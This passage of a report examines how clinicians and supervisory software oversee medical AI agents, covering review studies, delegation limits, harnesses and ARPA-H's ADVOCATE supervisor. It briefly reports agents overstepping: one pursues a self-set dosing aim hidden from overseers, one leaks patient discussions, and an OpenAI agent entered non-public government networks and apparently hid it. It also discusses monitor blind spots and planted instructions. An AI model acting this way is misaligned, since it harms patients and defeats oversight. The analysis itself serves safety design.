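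### What the simulation found

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement in 60 scripted cases. Patient actors played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with an early-career primary care physician. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to interview by text, withhold advice, and write a note and message. Experienced physicians then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the outcome.

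| Outcome | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that avoided individualized advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Messages the reviewer agreed to send, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer's final decision judged appropriate | 50.0% | 28.3% | 40.0% |
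| Cases in which editing improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

With a physician reviewing each group's work, g-AMIE did better than either human group. The reviewers' contribution is less clear. Across all three groups, they thought about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant change. But in g-AMIE's 60 cases, independent raters found that editing improved the list of diagnoses in 4 and made it worse in 13. They also judged that the reviewer had edited the patient message inappropriately in 43.3% of cases.

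Despite these figures, reviewers consistently corrected invented details, which appeared in about one in eight of g-AMIE's notes, and often added urgent referrals or safety warnings that the ratings may not capture well. Their edits tended to improve g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up but worsen its choice of tests. Some of the decline in ratings could also be regression toward the mean, because a draft that starts with a high rating has more room to fall. Still, a hospital can't assume that a physician's edits make an agent's work more accurate, so in a trial of its own agent, it should have independent clinicians rate the work before and after editing.

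Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text, but it was still much more than a quick signature. The consultation times came from an earlier study, and the saving over a spoken visit may be smaller because typing is slow. Reviews of g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. In interviews, reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding. They were trying to write for the patient, the next clinician and the billing department at once.

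The comparison with clinicians has serious limits, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Physicians normally tell patients what they think as they go, and medical schools teach them to link their questions to possible diagnoses. In this study, they had to withhold their conclusions in a text chat, with no training in the format. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) states that the setup probably understates clinicians' abilities considerably, and that the results don't mean g-AMIE is superior to them. The reviewers had no specific training for their task either. The cases were constructed, the patients were actors, and Google's parent company paid for the study.

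g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career physicians. These figures came from an automated grader that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model g-AMIE uses. Human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses, so it probably was more accurate, but the size of the gap is less certain.

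Asynchronous review can also delay urgent care, a weakness that scripted cases can't reveal because the actors' conditions don't worsen while they wait. A real patient who reports vomit that looks like coffee grounds may need care the same day, but telling her to go to the hospital would probably count as individualized advice, which g-AMIE must leave to the physician. The heart-failure patient who is dizzy with a blood pressure of 96/58 can't wait until Thursday either. Clinics using this arrangement therefore need to sort the queue by urgency, set a deadline for each case and exempt emergency instructions from the ban on advice.

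### A physician watching every chat

Live supervision avoids a queue for approval. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version could tell patients about possible diagnoses, presented as topics to discuss with their clinician.

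A physician watched every chat through a video call in which the patient shared the screen. Seven physicians took turns in this role. They were to stop the chat if they saw:

- an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else
- significant distress caused by the conversation
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The physicians watching the 100 chats stopped none of them. This is better evidence than another simulation would be, because real patients bring muddled stories and real worries. It shows that a closely supervised AI could interview such patients, and even discuss diagnoses with them, without the physicians seeing a reason to end the conversation.

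The count of stopped chats can miss mistakes that AMIE made. Supervisors spoke to a patient during a chat three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. They also spoke with every patient straight after the chat, so they had little reason to stop it over a mistake they could correct ten minutes later. The count also includes only problems that supervisors noticed. The researchers planted no errors, so nobody knows how many the supervisors would have missed.

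Zero events in 100 chats is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. If the two models count as different agents, each had only about 50 chats, and the upper limit on the true rate for each is about 6%.

The patients were also a relatively low-risk group. Clinic staff had already judged that they didn't need emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Two people still turned out during the chat to have an excluded problem, because the reason recorded for their visit wasn't what they wanted to discuss. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing the system or questioning its answers. No patient needed to go to an emergency department, so the study couldn't test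 whether AMIE would send someone there. The study had no comparison group, and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that it can't show how much AMIE improves on ordinary care.

Brodeur and colleagues call live supervision a possible gold standard for safety, but a resource-intensive one. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If each chat took half an hour, including setup and the conversation afterwards, supervising one for every visit would take physicians 726 hours. A second clinician would then see each patient as usual. The supervising physician could have taken the history herself in that time, so live supervision makes sense for a trial but saves no labor in routine use.

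Some services try to have one doctor supervise several conversations. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, whose replies a general practitioner must rate within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit a reply or take over, but a bad reply could go uncorrected for those 15 minutes. Neither arrangement suits the heart-failure agent, which handles 400 patients day and night and does most of its work without talking to anyone. A person watching it would mostly see it reading records and waiting for blood tests.

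### What a review screen should show

A physician who isn't watching the agent work depends on what the screen shows her. To design the cockpit, Vedadi and colleagues asked ten physicians what they would need in order to approve an AI's diagnosis and plan. All ten preferred a note in the SOAP format because it matched how they already think through a case. They also wanted to be able to edit the note and to see the full transcript so they could check where a claim came from.

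That screen suits an interview that is already over. An agent treating someone for 12 weeks also has aims, a history of actions and a plan for next week, and a SOAP note has no obvious place for aims the agent set for itself. The table shows what a cardiologist might see in week seven. It combines two of the example's earlier mistakes, the potassium aim of 5.0 and the outdated discharge letter.

| Part of the screen | What it might show | What the cardiologist could do |
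|---|---|---|
| Current sub-goals | Keep potassium below 5.0. Set by the agent in week 3; the clinic's limit is 5.5. Holding back two drugs. | Change the aim to 5.5 |
| Actions taken | Two potassium tests, one small beta-blocker increase. No home blood pressure for nine days. | Ask a nurse to phone |
| Next steps | Repeat potassium on Monday. No dose increase planned before week 9. | Bring the increase forward |
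| Sources | "Stopped potassium supplement", from a discharge letter 14 months old. The pharmacy refilled it last week. | Correct the record |
| Uncertainty | Potassium may be high because of spironolactone or the supplement. Asking the patient would help settle it. | Have someone ask before changing a drug |
| Options rejected | Accept potassium up to 5.5. Add a potassium binder. | Choose one of them |

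The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. Physicians who used the cockpit could only send the message or request a follow-up, and they told the researchers they wanted to phone the patient, schedule tests or arrange emergency care directly. With different options, they might have made different decisions. Similarly, a reviewer who sees that the agent is pursuing a bad goal can't correct it if they can only approve or refuse today's order.

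Showing the model's entire reasoning is a poor substitute for a screen like this. Brodeur and colleagues chose not to give physicians AMIE's reasoning traces, the text the model produces while working toward an answer, because nobody would have had time to read them before the visit. When they analyzed the traces afterwards, they found that AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on but wasn't associated with whether its diagnoses were right. That finding is also a reason to describe uncertainty as a specific open question, as in the table, rather than as a score such as "82% confident". A nurse who reads "Is she still taking the supplement?" knows what to do next.

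An agent's statement of its own aims could also be wrong. The clinic can check it by changing only the potassium level in a test record. If the stated aim is to stay below 5.0, the agent should hold back an increase at 5.2 and allow it at 4.8. If it acts the same at both levels, the stated aim doesn't describe what is driving its decisions. The list of actions taken should come from the system's logs, not from the agent.

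Every extra line takes time to read, though, and many of the reviewers' edits to g-AMIE's notes only made them shorter. The heart-failure screen could show what has changed since the last review and keep the rest one click away. But it should always show aims that the agent set for itself, because an aim that hasn't changed for six weeks may be why treatment has stalled.

Clinicians also have to look at what they are asked to review. In the Boston study, clinicians reported in 16 of 60 post-visit surveys that they hadn't had a chance to look at the AMIE transcript or summary before the visit. Staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system. This doesn't seem to have caused harm, since the clinicians were about to see the patients anyway. If their review had been the safeguard, more than a quarter of those patients would have gone without it.

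### Who should give an opinion first?

A cardiologist who reads the agent's plan before forming her own may adopt it, which is one route to automation bias. Asking for her opinion first might help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both sequences with 70 US physicians, who diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour.

One group saw an analysis by a customized version of GPT-4 before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise their answers afterward. In both groups, the AI could produce a table listing each diagnosis, whether it came from the physician, the AI or both, and the evidence for and against it.

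| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, scores were 8.9 points higher when the AI was seen first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). That order may also have been slightly faster, at about 10.5 minutes per case compared with 11.5.

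This doesn't settle which order is safer, because GPT-4 usually did better on these cases than the physicians did alone, and being influenced by an adviser that good raises the average score. When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order protects patients better when the AI is wrong.

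The physician's answers also influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them first, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. This happened even though Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to disregard the physician's answers. A physician who shares her diagnoses before getting the AI's second opinion may therefore mistake a repetition of her own views for independent confirmation.

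A better design would have the agent save its plan and the cardiologist write down her view before either sees the other's. The screen would then show where they differ. For the heart-failure patient, she might write only "aim for full doses, accept potassium up to 5.5", and the screen would show that the agent's limit is 5.0. This would take perhaps a minute per plan, or under seven hours for 400 patients, which is practical for plans but not for every blood test.

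Writing an answer before seeing the agent's doesn't guarantee independent judgment, since it didn't reduce over-reliance in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues. The record it leaves may be a more dependable benefit, because a clinic can later check how often the agent changed a cardiologist's mind and whether those changes were for the better.

### Making some approvals harder

An extra step can make a reviewer stop and think. Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, propose an "AI Resident" that takes over repetitive digital work from clinicians. It would prepare low-risk work that follows a protocol, with links to the sources, for a clinician to review. The design would deliberately add friction when a task enters a high-risk stage, and otherwise try to reduce the clinician's workload. The article is an opinion piece that offers a reasonable design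 but no evidence that it works.

In the heart-failure clinic, the agent could assemble blood results and draft a routine message with almost no extra steps for the cardiologist. Before it started spironolactone in a patient with poor kidney function, she might have to enter the latest potassium and kidney results herself, or give a reason for going ahead. Entering the results forces her to look at them, whereas she would soon click through an "Are you sure?" box without reading it.

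Some evidence from outside medicine supports the general idea. In a 2021 experiment that Vedadi and colleagues cite, Zana Buçinca and co-authors found that making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Clinicians who dislike a safeguard may get around it, for example by copying the values from the agent's summary.

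Friction also takes time. If each check takes 45 seconds, applying it to all 53 dose changes a day adds 40 minutes, while applying it to the riskiest five adds less than four. Suppose the check raises the share of serious errors that the cardiologist catches from 40% to 70%, each error does 1,000 units of harm, and each check has a downside equivalent to 1 unit of harm. The check then prevents 0.02 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 6 units of harm per order if 2% of orders contain a serious error, but only 0.6 units, less than its downside, if 0.2% do.

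If raising a dose takes an extra minute and postponing it takes none, tired staff will postpone more often, and undertreatment is already the usual problem in heart failure. The clinic should therefore also require a written reason for the third postponement in a row.

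## What keeps an agent within limits when no one approves each step?

If a cardiologist approves only plans and the riskiest tenth of dose changes, the heart-failure agent makes the other 2,880 changes without her approval. This is bounded delegation, in which an agent may take listed actions within set limits without having each one approved. The limits take the place of her approval, so they have to hold even when the agent's reasoning is wrong.

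### The parts of a delegation

A clinic that delegates dose changes has to write down much more than a dose range. The table gives one possible set of terms.

| Part | What the clinic might write |
|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Raise or lower one of the four drugs by one step, order listed blood tests, and send messages from approved templates. Nothing else. |
| Dose and time limits | At most one change per patient every seven days, and no increase without a potassium result from the past week |
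| Identity and permissions | An account of its own, which works only for enrolled patients and expires after 12 weeks |
| Reversible acts first | If two options look equally good, take the one that is easier to undo |
| Escalation triggers | Potassium of 5.5 or more, dizziness with low blood pressure, no home readings for five days, or a third postponement |
| Log | Every record read and every action taken or refused, stored where the agent can't edit it |
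| Stop control | A nurse can suspend one drug, one patient or the whole agent |
| Safe state | What each patient takes, and who follows up, once the agent stops |

A list of allowed actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because nobody can foresee every harmful action. The agent that told a patient to take two of her old tablets had no permission to prescribe, but it could send her any message. If dose instructions can come only from a template that the software fills in from a valid order, the agent can't send a message like that.

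An agent needs limits on the combined effect of its actions as well as on each action. Raising spironolactone on Monday and sacubitril/valsartan on Tuesday could each be within the rules, but both drugs raise potassium. The clinic can also cap the total number of dose changes the agent makes each day across all patients. If the agent normally lowers five doses a day and tries to lower sixty, the cause is more likely to be a faulty laboratory feed than sixty sick patients, and the software should pause the changes until someone has checked them.

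The agent needs its own identity because an agent that uses a cardiologist's login can do everything the cardiologist can, and no one can tell from the log which of them changed an order. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a meeting agent that joined a video call of hospital physicians in Ontario in 2024 through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. Outsiders could also take over an agent by planting instructions in text it reads, and narrow permissions limit what they could then do.

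Many hospitals may not know which agents they have. In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, 72% said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata sells digital security, so it has a commercial interest in that finding. Its chief medical officer recommends credentials that let an agent do one task for a set time, which would suit a 12-week course of treatment.

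The log has to be kept where the agent can't alter it. Bettelheim also reports that in 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health spending in Australia entered non-public parts of a government network and appeared to try to hide what it had done.

A preference for reversible acts is sensible but can mislead an agent that adjusts drugs. The agent can cancel a blood test or lower a dose it raised last week, but it can't recall a message that the patient has already read. Each decision to wait another week also looks reversible, so the preference needs a limit, such as one that triggers on the third postponement. In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) propose that high-risk treatments and irreversible outcomes automatically trigger a human decision. They would also let a clinician, the patient or the patient's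 representative reject the agent's decision, and would record who did so.

An escalation trigger must specify who is alerted, how soon they must respond and who is contacted if they don't. If a potassium result of 6.2 mmol/L arrives on Saturday night and the alerted nurse doesn't answer within half an hour, the software should call the physician on duty and send the patient an approved message about emergency care.

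### Stopping the agent safely

The clinic has to define the safe state by drug and by time since the last change in treatment. Staying on current doses works for a patient who has been stable for a month, but not for one who has just started spironolactone, unless somebody takes over her blood tests. Stopping all the drugs would be worse, since suddenly withdrawing a beta-blocker can cause harm.

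Stopping the agent also creates a lot of work. The agent makes about 267 dose changes a week (3,200 over 12 weeks), so stopping it on a Friday afternoon could leave two-thirds of the clinic's 400 patients with a change less than a week old. Reviewing those changes at five minutes each would take about 22 hours. Staff without that time may hesitate to stop an agent they distrust.

Stopping only part of what the agent does makes that choice easier. UpDoc's insulin software has locks that prevent an inappropriate dose increase when a patient reports new symptoms or data that don't fit the protocol, according to Innolitics' *K253281 · Updoc, Inc.* (2025), a summary of the company's FDA filing. The heart-failure clinic could suspend dose increases but use ordinary software to keep the scheduled blood tests running and send any result above the limit straight to a nurse.

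### A fixed layer that judges each step

Written instructions are a weak way to enforce such limits, because a language model may misinterpret or fail to follow them. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing the limits in a harness, which is separate software between the agent and the patient's care. When the agent proposes a step, the harness determines whether to allow it, what evidence it requires and whether a clinician must intervene.

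The agent needs permission for each of what Xu and colleagues call clinical AI skills, such as estimating fracture risk. Each skill needs a card that lists its purpose, the patients it suits, its inputs and units, its known failures and when a person must review the result. The harness blocks any skill without a card and any use outside the card's terms.

Suppose the heart-failure agent proposes a one-step increase in sacubitril/valsartan. The harness has four layers, which would handle the proposal as follows:

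- The safety guardrails check that the potassium result has a date, a unit and a source, and that it is below 5.5.
- The skill registry confirms that the clinic has registered this kind of increase for adults who are not on dialysis, and that the patient is one of them.
- The orchestration layer checks where the patient is in her treatment, for example that two weeks have passed since her last increase and no other change is under way.
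- The audit layer records the inputs, the versions of the rules, the result and anything a clinician did in response.

The harness sends the order only if every check succeeds. Otherwise it refuses the step or escalates it.

These checks would stop some of the failures in the running example. No card would cover the message about taking two tablets, and the 14-month-old discharge letter would fail a rule that medication data must be less than 90 days old. But the checks would miss the agent's private aim of keeping potassium below 5.0, because the harness, like a cardiologist who signs orders, judges only what the agent proposes. The clinic would need a rule triggered by elapsed time. For instance, the harness could alert the cardiologist when a patient's results have allowed an increase for three weeks and the agent hasn't made one.

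The harness also takes away some of the freedom that makes an agent useful. Xu and colleagues oppose letting a language model choose freely among skills because they think this makes treatment paths unstable and accountability unclear. They would have people define the permitted branches in advance, and the pathway would stop when a case fits none of them. For example, a patient whose dizziness began after a fall might fit no branch and go to a nurse. That is safe, but the agent saves little time if a third of patients go to a nurse.

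Nobody has tested the harness in patient care. Xu and colleagues developed it for osteoporosis and describe it as an architecture, not a set of validated modules. They acknowledge that it can't make an unvalidated model safe, and that a technically correct guardrail can still fail if it gives staff too many alerts.

### Learning when to hand a case over

Fixed triggers cover only the situations somebody foresaw. A system can also learn from past cases when to escalate to a person, which researchers call learning to defer. The simplest method escalates whenever the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, but it doesn't account for whether a person would do better.

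A fuller method estimates two error rates for each kind of case, *a* for the agent and *h* for the clinician. If an error does *H* units of harm and the clinician's time costs *c*, the agent should hand over the case when:

(*a* − *h*) × *H* > *c*

Suppose *H* is 100 and *c* is 3.

| Kind of case | Agent's error rate | Nurse's error rate | Harm avoided by handing over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
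| Routine dose increase | 1% | 2% | −1 | Agent decides |
| Unexplained dizziness | 30% | 10% | 20 | Nurse decides |
| Muddled medication list | 20% | 19% | 1 | Get new information first |

The agent does badly with the muddled list, but the nurse would be reading the same list. Calling the pharmacy would help more than having the nurse decide instead.

The method needs records of how clinicians decide without the agent, and these records go out of date if staff lose practice. It also needs correct answers to learn from. If the developer treats clinicians' past decisions as correct, the system will learn their habit of leaving heart-failure prescriptions unchanged.

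The best-known clinical results come from breast screening. In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues reported on CoDoC, a system that learns whether to rely on an AI's reading of a scan or on the clinicians'. In a calculation using past mammograms from the United Kingdom, CoDoC would have reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% compared with the standard process with two readers, at the same rate of missed cancers.

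The Swedish MASAI trial tested a simpler rule in breast cancer screening. Software scored each mammogram for risk, and usually two radiologists read the highest-risk ones while one read the rest. Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that, among about 80,000 women, the reading workload fell by 44% and radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software, compared with 5.1 without it. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports letting software decide how many radiologists read a case, but not letting it skip human review.

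Disagreement between models could also signal a need for escalation. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI lists a 2025 study in which an ensemble of models checks a brain-hemorrhage detector in real time. All three systems judge one image at a time, whereas the heart-failure agent would have to recognize in week three that a patient needs human attention, even though the harm from carrying on might not show until week nine.

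### ADVOCATE

The US health research agency ARPA-H plans to combine limits, escalation and automated supervision in its ADVOCATE program. *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the agency's January call for bids, describes two AI agents. A clinician would "prescribe" the clinical agent to a patient with heart disease, and it could then change the patient's existing prescriptions on its own. A supervisory agent would monitor the clinical agent and either let each action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisory agent would trigger a hard stop and a switch to "safe mode".

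The supervisory agent's stated purpose is to move beyond the current practice of having clinicians review and approve a model's outputs before treatment. ARPA-H argues that because clinicians are scarce, a more autonomous agent will do more good. It still expects health systems to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations, so ADVOCATE would reduce approvals without ending them.

Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that program manager Haider Warraich, a cardiologist, wants the clinical agent to do what a cardiologist could do by phone, such as increasing a drug's dose. He expects the supervisory agent to be harder to build. John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, responded that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns.

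ARPA-H announced the winning teams in September 2026, with up to $33.7 million for the first year of a $62.7 million program. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc are each building a clinical agent, which they must submit to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts. Stanford University is building the supervisory agent. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the technology in their health systems, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate it independently. The program can drop a weak clinical agent and continue with the others, but only one team is working on supervision.

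The tests may not settle whether clinicians can stop approving each change. Kaiser Permanente plans to introduce the AI into physicians' workflow under cardiologist oversight, then run a randomized trial of about 2,500 heart-failure patients in which it assists physicians with treatment decisions. If patients do better with the AI, the trial will show that it helps cardiologists. Testing whether a supervisory agent can take over their approval would still require a study in which the agent approves the changes.

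### A rules layer and a supervisory agent

Pennic describes ADVOCATE's clinical agents as reasoning independently, using data from scales, blood pressure cuffs and medical records. At least two of the funded designs give their language models less freedom. In UpDoc's design, the language model holds the conversation, and a rules system built by clinicians checks every proposed action against approved protocols before it happens.

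Atman separates the two functions similarly. According to Hodson, a fixed engine with more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 dosing profiles makes Atman's clinical decisions and records the logic behind each one. A language model still interprets the patient's records, so the engine could apply the correct rule to information the model has misread.

Stanford's system, STEWARD, examines another team's agent in three stages, each using more computing power than the one before. The first looks for outliers by comparing the patient and the recommendation with clinical trial data, or with past decisions and guidelines where no trial data exist (Vuong, 2026, *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare*). The second applies rules to the facts behind the recommendation, including medical history, doses and drug interactions. In the third, an auditing agent researches the clinical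 agent's reasoning in depth and gives people a rationale they can inspect for each claim.

| | UpDoc's rules layer | Stanford's STEWARD |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | The company that builds the clinical agent | A separate team |
| Compares actions with | Protocols that clinicians approved | Trial data, guidelines, past decisions and the patient's record |
| Main strength | Clinicians can read and test the rules beforehand | May catch a bad decision that breaks no written rule |
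| Main weakness | Covers only what its builders foresaw | Its own judgment may be wrong |

A clinic should probably use both. The rules would always stop an increase at a potassium of 5.7. STEWARD might detect that a permitted increase makes no sense for a patient who has been vomiting for two days.

Neither is obviously suited to catching a bad sub-goal. Euan Ashley, who co-leads STEWARD, told Vuong that a case can have several correct answers and that his team focuses on detecting the wrong ones, which are fewer. A supervisor that judged each decision separately could accept twelve one-week delays in a row. If only unusual cases move from STEWARD's first stage to its third, those ordinary-looking delays would never reach the audit. ARPA-H does ask the supervisory agent to assess the risk of inaction as well as action, and to do that the agent would have to follow each patient's treatment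 over weeks.

### What 95% would mean

ARPA-H wants the clinical agent's serious error rate below 5% in the program's first year and below 3% in the second. The supervisory agent's ability to judge the clinical agent's accuracy should exceed 85%, then 95%. The solicitation doesn't define that ability in terms of sensitivity (the share of wrong actions the supervisor flags) or specificity (the share of sound actions it passes).

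The definition of accuracy matters. If the 95% target measures only the share of correct decisions, a supervisor could exceed it without catching any errors. For example, when 3% of actions are seriously wrong, a supervisor that approves every action is right 97% of the time.

Suppose the target did mean 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and that 300 of 10,000 actions were seriously wrong. The last column shows the results if the supervisor's sensitivity drops to 70% because it shares some of the clinical agent's blind spots.

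| | 95% sensitivity | 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors flagged | 285 | 210 |
| Serious errors missed | 15 | 90 |
| False alarms | 485 | 485 |
| Serious errors among the actions it passes | 0.16% | 0.97% |

In the earlier example, review was worthwhile only when the serious error rate was above 0.43%. The better supervisor brings the rate below that point, so clinicians could reasonably stop reviewing most of what it passes. The worse supervisor, which has shared blind spots, leaves the rate above it, so they should keep reviewing. The clinic couldn't tell from the number of alarms which supervisor it had, because the better one raises 770 and the worse one 695, which would just look like a slightly quieter month.

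To find out how often the supervisor passes a serious error, clinicians would have to review a random sample of the actions it passed. If they found no serious errors in about 310 actions, they could rule out a rate of 0.97% or higher with 95% confidence, assuming they didn't miss any.

Clinicians also have to review the supervisor's alarms. At five minutes each, 770 alarms take 64 hours, compared with 333 hours to review all 10,000 actions at two minutes each. But 63% of the alarms are false, and with that many false alarms, people learn to dismiss them without checking. If clinicians recognize only 70% of the real errors among the alarms, about 85 flagged errors still reach patients, far more than the 15 that the supervisor missed. A hospital could lose most of the benefit of an excellent supervisor if it neglects the people who answer its alarms.

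### Who supervises the supervisor?

The main arguments for AI supervision are scale and speed. The heart-failure agent works at night and on weekends, when no cardiologist is reading orders. Software can check the ten-thousandth order as thoroughly as the first, and ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to respond within a second by the end of the program's second year. Akshay Chaudhari, another of STEWARD's leaders, argues that critiquing work is usually easier than creating it. That is plausible for catching a wrong dose but less convincing for noticing a missing test, since omissions are hard for any reviewer to spot.

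The main argument against using a supervisory agent is that it and the clinical agent may fail together. ARPA-H requires the two to be technically independent, and wants them trained separately so that the supervisor doesn't learn to agree with the agent. Yet it also excludes building a foundation model from scratch, so all the teams will start from existing models. OpenAI is a partner in STEWARD, and UpDoc (2026) says that OpenAI has also joined its project. The announcements don't name the models either team will use, but the teams could share one. ARPA-H's evaluators should test whether the two systems fail together, using errors the clinical agents make on their own as well as planted ones.

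Independent information may matter more than independent software when one system supervises another. Even if the agent and its supervisor use different models, both will train partly on records from the same hospitals and read the same chart in use. If an old discharge letter wrongly says that the patient stopped her potassium supplement, both can easily repeat the error. A supervisor with access to pharmacy refills could check the letter against them.

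Bisson and colleagues propose an ethical reasoning module that reviews an agent's decisions and discusses them with the agent until the disagreement shrinks. The discussion might correct the agent, but it might also lead the module to drop a valid objection. The log Bisson and colleagues ask for would let people see which had happened, but only afterwards.

Stanford wants the FDA to qualify STEWARD as a development tool that makers of other monitoring systems could build on, and ARPA-H hopes that its supervisory agent will become the industry standard. One well-tested supervisor is probably better than twenty poor ones, but if one were widely adopted, a single blind spot could affect patients in hundreds of hospitals, whichever clinical agent they used.

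The supervisor can also do harm directly, because ARPA-H wants it to have live control over the clinical agent. A mistaken hard stop would leave the heart-failure clinic with 22 hours of urgent review. If the supervisor goes offline, the clinical agent should stop raising doses until the supervisor is back. The agent should still send alerts about dangerous results without the supervisor's check, since a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of a nurse's time and a patient with a potassium of 6.2 can't wait for the supervisor to return.

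## How should an agent's authority be widened, changed or withdrawn?

A clinic can start the heart-failure agent with no authority, add tasks one at a time, and take them back if results get worse. For each task, the clinic has to decide how much evidence is enough and notice when that evidence has gone out of date.

### From shadow mode to sampled review

In shadow mode, where nobody acts on the agent's decisions, the clinic can compare them with its clinicians' decisions. Where the two differ, independent cardiologists should judge both without knowing which came from the agent. Otherwise the clinic would only measure how closely the agent matches its staff, including their habit of leaving doses unchanged.

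Shadow mode tests single decisions better than it tests a course of treatment. Suppose the agent would have raised a dose in week three, but the cardiologist waited. The patient's later blood results reflect the cardiologist's choice, so the clinic never sees how the agent would have handled week four of its own plan. The clinic can properly test a 12-week plan only once the agent's proposals start to affect patients' treatment.

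| Stage | What the agent does | What should open it | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records decisions that nobody acts on | Good results on past cases | Repeated unsafe decisions |
| Review before action | Prepares orders that a clinician releases | Independent cardiologists rate its shadow decisions, including decisions to wait, at least as highly as the clinic's own | Reviewers miss planted errors, or approve orders faster than they could read them |
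| Review of every case afterward | Takes listed actions within limits, and a clinician checks each one within a day | Enough reviewed cases to rule out an unacceptable error rate | A serious error, or a backlog of unchecked cases |
| Sampled review | Takes the same actions, and a clinician checks a share of them | Few actions needed correcting, and patients did at least as well as under ordinary care | A serious error, an update, or a change in the mix of patients |

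The largest step in widening an agent's authority is moving from review before it acts to review afterward. A clinician still looks at every case, but by then the patient may already have taken the medication. On Liu and Liu's scale, this is the change from human-confirmed execution (A2) to bounded delegation (A3). Moving to sampled review saves more staff time but doesn't change who starts the action. Each task should move through the stages separately.

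### Putting the permission in writing

Liu and Liu propose two documents for managing an agent's authority. An automation scope of practice records what the agent may do and under what conditions, much like a nurse's scope of practice. An autonomy safety case links that permission to evidence from the place where the agent will work, and lists the remaining risks. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail already write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

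*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how an institution could draw up the scope of practice. Staff divide the workflow into tasks and assign each to one of four tiers, the strictest of which reserves the task for physicians. They choose the tier based on the task's clinical risk and urgency, how easily someone can check the output, and how much the task depends on a physician's judgment. They then ask whether anything calls for closer review, such as harm that would be severe or irreversible. Finally, they decide who may act on the output and who supervises.

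For the heart-failure agent's one-step dose increases, the two documents might contain entries like these.

| Scope of practice | Evidence in the safety case | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who are not on dialysis | 700 reviewed increases without a serious error | Few of those patients had weak kidneys |
| Potassium below 5.5 in the past week | The software refused every test order that broke the limit | The limit itself may be wrong |
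| A nurse on duty to take escalations | Nurses answered 95% of test alerts within half an hour | Nobody has tested a holiday weekend |

Writing the permission this way makes it easier to withdraw. If no nurse is on duty, the third condition fails and the permission lapses, even though the agent has done nothing wrong. Liu and Liu would withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that support it fail.

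They acknowledge that their examples don't establish that any delegated action is safe, and they call for independent evaluation of the burden on staff. Safety cases can also become a formality. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of a fatal crash of a British Nimrod aircraft found that the people preparing its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A vendor that wants its agent approved could easily make the same mistake.

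### Utah's prescription pilot

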